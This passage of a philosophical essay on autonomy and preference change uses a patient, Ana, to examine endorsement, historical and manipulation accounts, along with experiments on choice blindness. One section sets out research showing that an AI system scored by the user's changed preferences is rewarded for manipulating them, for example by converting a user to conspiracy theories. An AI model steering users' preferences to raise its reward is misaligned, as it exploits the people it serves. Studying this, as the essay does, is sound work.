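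Frankfurt tried to stop the regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. This satisfaction isn't itself a desire, so she doesn't need a further desire to endorse it. Gary Watson replaced the higher-order desire with a person's judgement that what she does makes sense in terms of her values, and Michael Bratman replaced it with her policies for how to live.

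These answers end the regress, but they don't rule out the nephew's influence on Ana. By the time he has finished, she feels no restlessness, judges that refusing is right and has a policy of sparing her family trouble. Resignation and heavy sedation can also leave a person with no resistance to her own motives. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes Frankfurt and Bratman, who answer the regress by looking at how a person's attitudes are structured, from a procedural group that includes Dworkin. Members of that group can exclude the nephew's influence by asking how Ana's approval came about, but they then need an account of which histories are acceptable.

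### A model in which actions change the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem of whom to ask mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly. It has a set *S* of states of the world, a set *A* of actions, a rule *T* for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function *R* that scores every step. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

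Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person can be in:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the rule *T* now specifies how an action changes the person as well as the world. The AI can therefore change the standard by which the person will judge it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach.

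In their example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it doesn't, he stays normal or returns to normal. Normal Bob gives 10 points to each step on which the AI leaves him alone and −100 to each step on which it shows him conspiracy theories, even if he would be a conspiracy theorist by then. When Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to each step on which the AI leaves him alone and 100 to each step on which it shows him more.

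To say which policy is best, one has to choose whose scores to add up over the *H* steps of the interaction. With the details of each step left out, three of the options are:

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}\qquad U_{\text{moment}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}$$

The initial standard uses Bob's evaluation at the start for every step. The moment-by-moment standard uses his evaluation at the time the AI takes each step, and the final standard uses his evaluation at the end for every step. The totals below are for three steps, with a normal Bob at the start.

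| Whose scores count | Never show him the material | Always show him the material | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Bob at each moment | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 | Always |

Under the moment-by-moment standard, the best choice depends on the length of the interaction. Over two steps, always showing Bob the material totals 0 and never showing it totals 20, so the AI should not show it. Over three or more steps, the believer's enthusiasm outweighs the normal Bob's single objection. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and no way back to the first. If the AI can earn a higher average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one, the moment-by-moment standard favors changing them over a long enough interaction. Under the final standard, a single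 step is enough to favor showing Bob the material, because it scores 100 rather than 10.

The initial standard gives a good result here only because Bob starts out normal. If he were a believer when the AI learned his preferences, the best policy by that standard would be to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

The initial standard doesn't even reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it and score every step of a poet's life −10. An AI that maximised his original scores would push him into poetry and keep him there. The same could happen to Ana if her doctors followed only her statement at 60 that she wants every treatment, and the treatments turned her into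 someone who wished they would stop.

In the conspiracy case, it seems obvious that the normal Bob should decide. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she gives −100 to each nudge, but once energised she gives 100 to each nudge and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, though Carroll and colleagues note that this could be paternalistic. No rule based only on the cognitive states, the scores and the effects of actions can both protect Bob and nudge Diana.

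A defender of the moment-by-moment standard could say that the scores are wrong, because the normal Bob would object more strongly than −100 if conversion were really terrible for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this turns the scores into votes. If the normal Bob raises his objection to −200, three steps of conspiracy theories total 0 and the AI leaves him alone. But the believer can then raise his score to 200 a step, which brings the total to 200, and the normal Bob has to respond again. The sum is meaningful only if there is a way to compare the scores of a person's different selves that doesn't come from either of them, and philosophers dispute whether there is one.

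Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI to judge everything. This rules out helping anyone improve on how they would have changed anyway, and it still leads the AI to push Derek into poetry. Another prohibits any change the AI would cause, which in most of their examples leaves the AI nothing to do. A third counts only the next step, so it rewards clickbait that pleases users now and disillusions them later. One could also pick a single cognitive state as the correct judge, but that requires already having made the decision the standard was supposed to help with.

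They conclude that all eight either risk encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive account of the best policy when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. They also admit that their reward functions score what the AI does but can't directly score a move from one cognitive state to another. This matters for the endorsement view because it leaves Bob no explicit way to object to being converted. Adding such scores would let the model represent preferences about preference change, but it wouldn't settle which of them to use, since Bob would presumably score his conversion badly beforehand and well afterward.

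### Asking every stage to approve

If neither Ana can be trusted alone, a natural response is to ask her at every stage. One version requires each Ana to approve only the next small change in herself. The nephew could meet this requirement by moving slowly. If he lowers her score for dependence from −50 to −110 over ten years, six points at a time, she may never see a step that seems worth objecting to, although at 60 she would have rejected the whole change if it had been proposed all at once.

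A stricter version requires Ana at every age to approve of the entire course of events. This rules out the nephew's influence, but it also lets Ana at 60 veto everything that follows. She would have vetoed her slow, untroubled drift to comfort care, and perhaps an honest conversation that changed her mind.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that is stricter still. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing:

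$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here π is the policy, "noop" stands for no operation, and *EU* is the expected total score by the standards of θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one it can't make better for any self without making it worse for another. No self can then complain that the AI left them worse off than if it had done nothing.

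The rule protects Bob, since he would rate constant conspiracy theories at −300 over three steps and being left alone at 30. It also forbids the personal trainer from ever nudging Diana, because her tired self objects, however much her energised self would lose without the nudges. Because the rule counts every self the person could reach, it gives a veto to selves that only manipulation would produce. Bob would welcome a service that sends him accurate corrections to false news stories. But if the AI could make him a conspiracy theorist, that self's objection would count against the service even if the AI never did so.

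Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings only inaction will satisfy the rule, and suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether the system should exist. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule as too cautious and instead keeps the final evaluation, with added limits. One limit rules out AI behaviour that is expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Another restricts how far and how fast the AI may shift those preferences compared with a chosen baseline.

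The first of these limits would rule out the nephew's one-sided selection of true stories, because it makes Ana too pessimistic about recovering. It might allow his sighs about the cost of her care, since they needn't give her a false belief. The limit on total change would eventually stop him, but it could also stop a hospice programme that changed her just as much with her full approval. Whoever sets the limits has to decide which influences to allow, and can't do so just by asking whether Ana endorses the change.

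Unanimity has a further problem when doing nothing is itself a choice about treatment. Because Ana at 60 and Ana at 70 disagree about the ventilator, the hospital's default policy decides what happens to her. Ana at 70 can block its use if the default is to leave her off it, and Ana at 60 can block withholding it if the default is to ventilate patients who can't breathe.

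## The view that what matters is how the change came about

Ana's nephew can give her both a preference and approval of it, so her doctors won't detect his influence by asking what she approves of, but they might by asking how she came to want what she wants. On the historical view, two people can want the same things and approve equally of wanting them, yet only one of them is autonomous, because of how each came to have those attitudes.

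Alfred Mele gave a well-known example in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. A university dean admires Ann, a philosopher who works all day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. The dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works all day too and, on reflection, fully approves of her new devotion. An observer who examined only the two women's present states of mind would find no important difference between them. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous in her devotion.

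Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a similar view about praise and blame. In one of his cases, a woman who worked hard to become kind receives the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and acts on them the next morning. Many people would hesitate to blame her. Frankfurt wouldn't have accepted her history as an excuse. He held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits the rest of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

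Mele holds that people can be responsible for what they do without having any particular kind of history, as long as they lack a certain bad one. A woman isn't responsible for an action if her values had long ruled out even wanting to do it, she was responsible for having those values, and recent manipulation she didn't consent to suddenly reversed them. The reversal must also leave her unable to bring herself to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values the manipulators gave her. These conditions cover overnight brainwashing but not Ana's nephew, who took years to change.

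### Whether she would have resisted

John Christman proposed a test in 1991 that also covers slow changes. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, she didn't resist the desire's development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Second, her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

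Suppose Ana's wish to fight faded without her noticing. To apply the test, imagine that a friend had read her old letters aloud when she was 65 and asked whether she minded the change. If she would have thought about it and not minded, her later preference passes. Suppose instead that her nephew gave her the later preference by choosing which stories to tell her. She would probably have been furious if she had watched him choose, so that preference fails.

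The more thorough nephew, who taught Ana that only a selfish woman would cling to life, is harder to judge. She might not have resisted him even if she had seen everything he did. The second condition rules out her preference if the guilt he instilled kept her from questioning him. But love for a relative and trust in a doctor also make people less inclined to question what they hear, and few would say that everyone who loves or trusts someone has lost their autonomy. Christman's test needs a further account of which influences inhibit reflection and which are a normal part of it.

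Christman's test does better than asking people afterwards whether they mind. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a man who is firmly opposed to adopting a child until the government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child, and when the government reveals its methods, he is glad it used them. His case passes the test Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which is whether the people nudged are happy with both the influence and the decision it led to. Pettigrew thinks the government's methods still seem incompatible with autonomy. Christman's first condition gives the same answer, because the man would have resisted if he had noticed the messages at the time.

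He might also have resisted something harmless. If he had known that babysitting for his neighbours would lead to adoption, he might never have agreed to do it. To find out whether he objects to the method or only to the result, one could ask whether he would accept the same method for something he already wants, such as subliminal messages that got him to exercise. A doctor could similarly ask Ana whether she would mind her nephew's selective storytelling if it had favoured the treatment she wanted at 60. The answer would be imperfect evidence, since people often excuse a method when they like the result.

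Christman later described autonomy in terms of not being alienated from one's desires. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) credits Christman with a crucial advance on Frankfurt's approach, because Christman takes into account how a person acquired her beliefs and desires over her life.

### An app that steers Ana toward cheaper care

At 69, Ana starts using a care-planning app from her health insurer, which pays far less for comfort care than for intensive treatment. Everything the app tells her is true. But its software has detected that she is most frightened late at night, after looking up her symptoms, so it sends her stories of hard deaths in intensive care at that time. It also lists comfort care first on every page. After a few months, she records a preference for comfort care.

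In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They contrast manipulation with persuasion, which openly offers people reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which openly leaves people no acceptable alternative. A manipulator has to hide the influence, because a person who knows about it can take it into account when deciding.

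On their account, the app manipulates Ana, and would do so even if comfort care were the better choice for her. In one of their examples, a woman plans to spend the evening drinking, though she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about how fattening alcohol is, and she stays sober. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say her friends manipulated her, even though she made what she considers the better decision.

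Suppose the app opens with a clear notice that the insurer saves money when members choose comfort care, and that the app sends its stories when members are most likely to be swayed. Ana reads the notice at noon and understands it. That night the stories frighten her as much as before. According to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, this is no longer manipulation. If she can resist the stories but gives in, bad reasons have persuaded her, and if she can't resist them, the app is coercing her.

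The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar disagree. They count it as manipulation when someone changes a person's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose options that advance her goals. A manipulator can do this by exploiting her emotions or the mental shortcuts she relies on, and many of these weaknesses affect even people who know they have them. Ashton and Franklin agree with Benn and Lazar, and add that manipulation lacks the target's permission.

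| What the app does | If manipulation must be hidden | If it can be open |
|---|---|---|
| Sends frightening stories at night and gives no explanation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Explains this only in terms and conditions that Ana never reads | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Explains it in a notice that she reads and understands | Persuasion or coercion | Manipulation, if fear still undermines her choice |
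| States the odds and the insurer's interest, and lets her choose when to read | Persuasion | Not manipulation |

Benn and Lazar's account fits the app with the notice better. It is odd to call this coercion, because people who are coerced know they have no acceptable alternative, whereas Ana at midnight believes she is making up her own mind. Calling it persuasion overlooks why the messages arrive when they do. A notice helps, since it gives her the chance to delete the app or wait until morning, but it doesn't make her any calmer at midnight.

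A drawback of dropping the requirement of secrecy is that much ordinary advertising then counts as manipulation. Benn and Lazar accept this, but they hold that manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads people to choose something much worse than they otherwise would have. By this standard, an advert for crisps hardly matters, but an app that affects whether people refuse a ventilator could be seriously wrong.

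They also point out that an influence can be weak on each person and still have a large effect on a group. Suppose 30% of the insurer's 100,000 members would choose comfort care without the app and 32% would choose it with the app, and the app never pushes anyone the other way. The app then changes the decisions of 2,000 people, who make up only one in sixteen of the 32,000 who choose comfort care. If Ana's doctors know only that she used the app and chose comfort care, they should conclude that the app probably isn't why she chose it. The insurer can therefore be doing something seriously wrong even though most of the members who choose comfort care would have chosen it anyway.

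Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, also thinks that manipulation is sometimes open, and proposes that carelessness is common to all manipulation. On this kind of account, a manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target good reasons. That describes the app's designers well, whether or not they include a notice.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Ana, for example, might take the app's stories to her doctor, check them against the odds for someone in her condition, and conclude that she wants comfort care anyway. The app would have manipulated her into raising the subject, but her preference would no longer depend on the manipulation.

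### Being able to stop

Nora Ammann, who writes about how AI systems may change people's values, asks what makes such a change legitimate. She takes the term from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures and not on whether every decision is wise. For her, the legitimacy of a change in values likewise depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. She judges legitimacy by how far the person determined the process themselves, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

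Ammann's examples all involve people who come to love jazz. One man falls asleep during a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he appreciates the music. He could have stopped at any time. A woman called Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Ammann considers his change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Between them is Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system plays a great many videos about it. Finley never set out to love jazz, and such a system may encourage compulsive viewing, but it interferes with self-control far less than the cult does. (Ammann also worries that systems which predict people's values can change them in the process.)

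Ana's hospice work resembles the example of patient listening. She chose it because she hoped to become calmer, and she could have given it up any week. With the app, her position is more like Finley's. She can delete it, but its late-night stories make her less likely to reflect on whether she should.

Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point. She leaves open whether legitimacy comes in degrees and whether every change must be either legitimate or illegitimate. She also wants to see how the criterion applies to parenting and education before relying on it more widely.

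One difficulty is that some worthwhile changes require giving up the power to stop. Suppose Ana goes on a ten-day silent retreat where the staff keep her car keys, because most people want to leave on the third day but are glad on the tenth that they stayed. She can't change course for a week, yet few would call the result illegitimate. A defender of the view could say that she exercised self-determination when she agreed to the rules. But Elsa may also have gone to her first few meetings freely. The difference seems to be that Ana knew what she was agreeing to and when it would end, so a fuller account would have to include what people know when they commit.

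### Drifting by small steps

When Ana's wish to fight fades, no one is manipulating her, so the accounts of manipulation don't apply. She didn't notice the change, but she could have stopped it if she had.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit studied changes like this in her work on decisions of different sizes. In a small decision, a shopper facing a row of identical boxes of corn flakes just takes one, since deliberating would be pointless (Oxford University Press, 2021). In medium decisions people compare their options, while big decisions can transform the person who makes them. *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. *Opting* contrasts people who face a big decision as such with people who convert and people who drift. Someone who drifts takes small steps that add up to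 a large change, without ever deciding on the whole.

Suppose Ana postpones a scan at 62 because her sister is visiting. At 64 she switches to a doctor closer to home, who happens to refer few patients to hospital. At 66 she turns down a knee operation because she would miss a summer by the sea. Each decision has a sensible reason, but none of these is a reason to prefer comfort care when gravely ill. By 70 she has become someone who avoids hospitals, and she wants comfort care partly because it would let her keep avoiding them. If a doctor asks her why she wants it, she can explain each earlier decision but not the preference that resulted.

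The case for treating drift as a defect relies on a comparison with beliefs. If Ana believed that ventilators are agonising and then found she had no evidence for it, she ought to check the belief or drop it. One might expect her to take at least as much care with a preference that could lead to her death.

But preferences differ from beliefs here. A person's reasons for wanting things eventually end in something they want for no further reason, and that isn't a mistake. Ana's wish to fight at 60 may have had no better basis than her later wish for comfort care, since she may have picked it up from a father who never gave in to anything. If having no reason were a defect, both preferences would have it, and her doctors would have no grounds for returning to the older one. More plausibly, drift merely lacks a justification. Ana's drift to comfort care doesn't show that she was wiser at 70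 or that anything had gone wrong.

This conclusion has limits. Ana might have lost her wish to fight because an undiagnosed thyroid disorder made her apathetic. Nobody would have steered her, but her preference would fail Christman's second condition because the disorder inhibited her reflection. Or her preference at 60 might have come from months of careful thought about what she owed her family, and those obligations might still exist. She would then have changed her preference without reconsidering her reason for the old one, and her doctors could fairly ask why she no longer gives that reason weight.

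### Sour grapes

Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. He used the fox to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without realising it when their options shrink. He contrasted these with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to suit their situation.

Suppose Ana came to think intensive care was not worth having after her local intensive care unit closed. Her doctors could apply the withdrawal test by telling her the unit has reopened. If she still doesn't want intensive care, she may have learned something about it that is true whether or not the unit is open, or her preference may have become a habit.

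Elster's contrast doesn't explain why adapting without realising it should reduce autonomy. One answer is that sour grapes can work only if the person doesn't know the cause. If Ana realised that she looks down on intensive care only because she couldn't have it, she could hardly keep taking her low opinion of it seriously. An influence that has to stay hidden prevents her from deciding for herself what to want. Character planning can still work when the person knows the cause. Ana could recognise that the nearest unit is now three hours away, decide that she had better make her peace with it, and work at doing so.

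This answer resembles the claim that manipulation must be hidden, except that no one is hiding anything. It also explains why it matters whether the health board closed the unit to save money or to make local people stop wanting intensive care. The board would be steering them only in the second case, but Ana could be equally unaware of the influence in both.

When a woman who was never allowed to go to school says she has no wish to study, Sen and Nussbaum are concerned about what she lacks as well as how she came not to want it. On their approach, one could object to her contentment even if she had reached it deliberately and with full knowledge. But whoever objects has to judge which lives are lacking, and that judgment may be wrong. Many people with disabilities say they are content. If an outsider dismissed this as adaptation, they could fairly answer that he is assuming their lives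 are bad, since people without disabilities have also adapted to their circumstances.

Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair at 70 and minds it much less than she expected to at 60. She knows that she has adapted, so her contentment doesn't depend on ignorance, and she may have found that she can still do most of what she enjoys. Her doctors would have no reason to give her view of life in a wheelchair less weight than the fears she had before she tried it.

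### What children could not have assessed

Ana's father taught her as a child that a decent person fights to the end. At six she could not have judged whether this was a good way to form her values, so it doesn't help to ask what she would have done if she had paid attention to it. One could ask her at 40 instead, but she would then judge her father's lessons by values they helped to form. The appeal to endorsement led to the same regress. But upbringing can't destroy autonomy in general, because someone with no upbringing would have hardly any values to live by.

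Mele's negative requirement avoids this problem. Ana had no settled values for her father to erase, so her history contains nothing that Mele rules out. But Mele's conditions also don't rule out a cult that raises children from birth. He says this is why he doesn't use young children as counterexamples.

Mele still thinks that how children get their values can matter. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is only just becoming responsible for what he does. Manipulators give Mickey a nasty child's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Michael McKenna argues that the manipulation makes no difference to Mickey's responsibility, because a child's first values are "dumb luck" however he gets them. Mele replies that Mickey had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions, and so had some small control over the values he lost. Mele adds that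 Mickey would almost certainly not have been unkind without the manipulation.

Another of Mele's thought experiments suggests a better standard for upbringing. Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs and values and a strong ability to shed any of them. Mele isn't sure that such a being is possible. If she is, he thinks she could hold her values autonomously from the start, although she chose none of them. An acceptable upbringing, then, might be one that leaves children able to question and give up what they were taught. Ana's father meets this standard if he let her argue with him, but a cult that punishes questions does not.

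This standard is attractive, but anyone who adopts it concedes a good deal to opponents of the historical view. If what matters is Ana's ability to revise her values now, then how she got them matters only because some upbringings damage that ability. A woman who grew up in a cult and learned at 30 to question everything she believed would be as autonomous as anyone else. A defender of the historical view can accept this about childhood and still insist that history matters separately for adults, because they already have values that someone could override.

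### Conversion

People also change in ways that their reasons don't fully explain, even when nobody manipulates them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some of these changes transformative experiences, and Pettigrew's examples include becoming a parent, moving to a new country and learning that one has a terminal illness. A woman who prefers her life without children may expect that she would come to prefer being a parent if she adopted a child. If she adopts, her earlier values don't fully explain her later ones.

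The historical view handles this better than a view that requires reasons for the whole change. The woman can be autonomous as a parent because she freely chose to adopt, knew that it might change what she cared about, and wasn't pushed by someone who hid what they were doing. Similarly, Ana's choice to volunteer at a hospice could make the resulting change her own, even if she couldn't have known what she would come to value there.

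Conversions that nobody chooses are a more serious problem. Suppose Ana's heart stops when she is 66. Doctors revive her, and she wakes up with no fear of death and no wish to fight it. She hasn't learned anything that would justify this change. Her long-held values changed radically overnight without her consent, much like those of the kind woman whom manipulators turned into a killer. The main difference is that nobody manipulated Ana, so Mele's conditions, which require manipulation, don't apply to her. Those conditions might apply if surgeons had secretly produced the same change in her brain.

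A defender could say that this difference matters because the surgeons would be replacing her will with their own, while a heart attack has no will. That explains why Ana would have a complaint against the surgeons. But it is less clear why the difference should matter to doctors who want to know whether the preference is hers, since her brain could have changed in the same way in both cases.

Alternatively, a defender of the historical view could say that both changes bypass Ana's control over what she values, so neither preference is fully hers on the first morning, though either might become hers later. If she spends four years talking it over with friends, sits with a dying neighbour, and still isn't afraid when her own health gets worse, she has had many chances to reject the new outlook and has kept it. The defender can count those four years too, since they are part of how she came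 to hold the preference she has at 70.

The same reply implies that Beth's devotion to philosophy could become her own after enough years, even though brainwashers started it. Some people will find that hard to accept, though it is easier to accept if her new values leave her able to ask whether philosophy is worth all her time, and if she knows what the dean did. If Ana still felt too guilty to question what the thorough nephew had taught her, his influence would fail this standard no matter how many years had passed.

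## What experiments show about telling reasoned change from drift

Whichever of these views Ana's doctors accept, they have to find out why she changed. A philosopher can stipulate that a dean hired brainwashers, but Ana's doctors have to work from some old forms, a few appointment notes and whatever she said about her wishes. Experiments give some idea of how much they can learn from such evidence, though most concern politics, money or kidney decisions involving strangers, and most last days or weeks, not ten years.

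### The same choice, ten times over

In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues had 1,410 people choose between pairs of imaginary patients, 60 pairs per session, with sessions about two days apart. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions; 132 of them completed all five. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

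On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features were evenly divided.

Response stability is the share of times a person gives their more common answer to a pair of patients. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times scores 0.8, regardless of the order of the answers. A woman who picks B only on her third and seventh viewings therefore gets the same score as one who picks A eight times and then B at both viewings in the last session, though the first seems to have slipped twice and the second seems to have changed her mind.

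Model stability compares the rules that people seem to be following. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to a person's 60 answers, which estimated how much weight she gave to each feature. They then had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs and measured how far the models agreed beyond what chance would produce:

$$MS=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

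If the models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so two sessions can produce different models of a person whose preferences did not change.

Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

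| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and came to rely on even fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features but also came to rely on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed how much each one counted |

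They measured the number of features in use by the entropy of the weights, where $w_k$ is the share of the total weight that falls on feature *k*:

$$H=-\sum_k w_k\ln w_k$$

If a person gives equal weight to four features, the entropy of her weights is about 1.39. If she later puts 70% of the weight on one feature and 10% on each of the others, the entropy drops to about 0.94. If she considers only one feature, the entropy is zero.

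People whose answers were stable tended to move towards lower entropy. They may have been getting tired and saving effort by looking only at what mattered most to them, or they may have been working out what they thought and dropping the features that turned out not to matter, and the choices look the same in both cases.

The groups that kept using many features are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may have thought that a decision about someone's life deserves fresh consideration each time. Slow deliberation isn't a sign of settled views either, because people who took longer over the repeated pairs were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

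Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices rarely reveal why a particular person changed, and that researchers need data about people's reasons. Choices might reveal more if researchers offered people a bonus for taking special care over one batch of pairs. If people went back to weighing more features, the simpler rule was probably a shortcut. But this experiment requires changing the conditions under which people choose, and Ana's doctors have only a record of her past choices.

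The people who finished all five sessions also reported how much each feature had influenced them. Those in the two groups with stable answers named more features than their fitted models suggested they used. They may have described a more thorough decision than the one they made, or some features may have mattered to them only in close cases, which a simple model would miss. The differences between the groups were borderline, and they disappeared when people ranked the features instead of scoring them.

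### Defending a choice one didn't make

Choices may not reveal why people change, and an experiment published in 2005 by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues suggests that asking people may be unreliable too. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used a magician's trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People pointed out the switch in only 13% of these trials. In many of the others, they explained what they liked about a face they had just turned down. Johansson and Hall's group calls this choice blindness.

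People can also fail to notice changes to their recorded political opinions, which they might expect to know better. Before a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered people's answers to a political survey to match the opposing side. People detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such swaps have lasting effects. In the first experiment, 140 people in Sweden used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy statements from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the other side of the midpoint. People accepted about half of the altered answers. A week later they rated the statements again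 on paper. When they had accepted an alteration, 41% of their new ratings were on the opposite side from their original answer, compared with 12% for unaltered answers. In a second experiment with 232 people, the figures were 47% and 17%.

These figures overstate the effect of the swap, because people mostly accepted alterations to answers they had been less sure of, and those answers might have changed anyway. A fairer comparison also includes the alterations that people corrected. In the first experiment, about 26% of all altered answers had crossed the midpoint after a week, compared with 12% of unaltered ones. In the second, the figures were about 27% and 17%. This effect is smaller but still considerable for a single false entry on a screen.

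Half of the participants also had to explain each answer aloud. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who explained it moved about 10 points further towards the false answer when they rated the statement again a few minutes later. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people can talk themselves into a position by giving reasons for it. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations, so those who still accepted one may already have had weaker views. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, which could be due to chance.

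Suppose that when Ana is 66, a clerk at her clinic ticks the wrong box, and her file lists her as preferring comfort care. At her next check-up, a nurse reads this out and asks why. Ana doesn't remember exactly what she said, so she looks for reasons and finds good ones, such as having seen friends suffer in hospital and not wanting to be a burden. She goes home thinking of herself as someone who prefers comfort care. Her file now includes her explanation, so a doctor who reads it later would take this for a reasoned change. *Depolarizing American voters*, a choice-blindness study, suggests that such changes happen in roughly this way, with people interpreting their own survey answers much as an observer would and inferring what their reasons must have been.

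Not every experiment has found such large effects. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the method in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote. People were also less confident about altered answers than about untouched ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. So if a nurse asked Ana how sure she was, low confidence might be a useful warning that something was wrong with the file.

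### Noticing without objecting

In these experiments, a swap counts as undetected if the person doesn't object to it, but people may notice and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people, who chose between pictures on a computer screen. The computer showed each of them the wrong picture in eight of 30 trials, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards the experimenters explained the trick and asked the participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

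With colour photographs, people objected to 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of those they had let pass. Their pupils also widened at these swaps. Some people thought they had pressed the wrong key, and most of those who never objected thought the swaps were part of the experiment. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the 2005 experiment, people identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't report.

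The evidence is strong for the photographs. For the faces, people may never have noticed a swap, or they may have noticed it and then forgotten it, since strangers' faces are hard to remember. Their pupils widened even at swaps they didn't identify later, but this shows only that something in them responded to the mismatch, not that they were aware of it.

If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the earlier experiments suggested. Recorded reasons are still not much more trustworthy, because in the photograph experiment, eight of the ten people who never objected said they had simply explained the picture in front of them. But the finding does suggest that the nurse could guard against errors by telling Ana that the clinic's forms are sometimes wrong and asking whether hers records what she really said. If people mostly keep quiet out of politeness or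 confusion, this should catch many errors.

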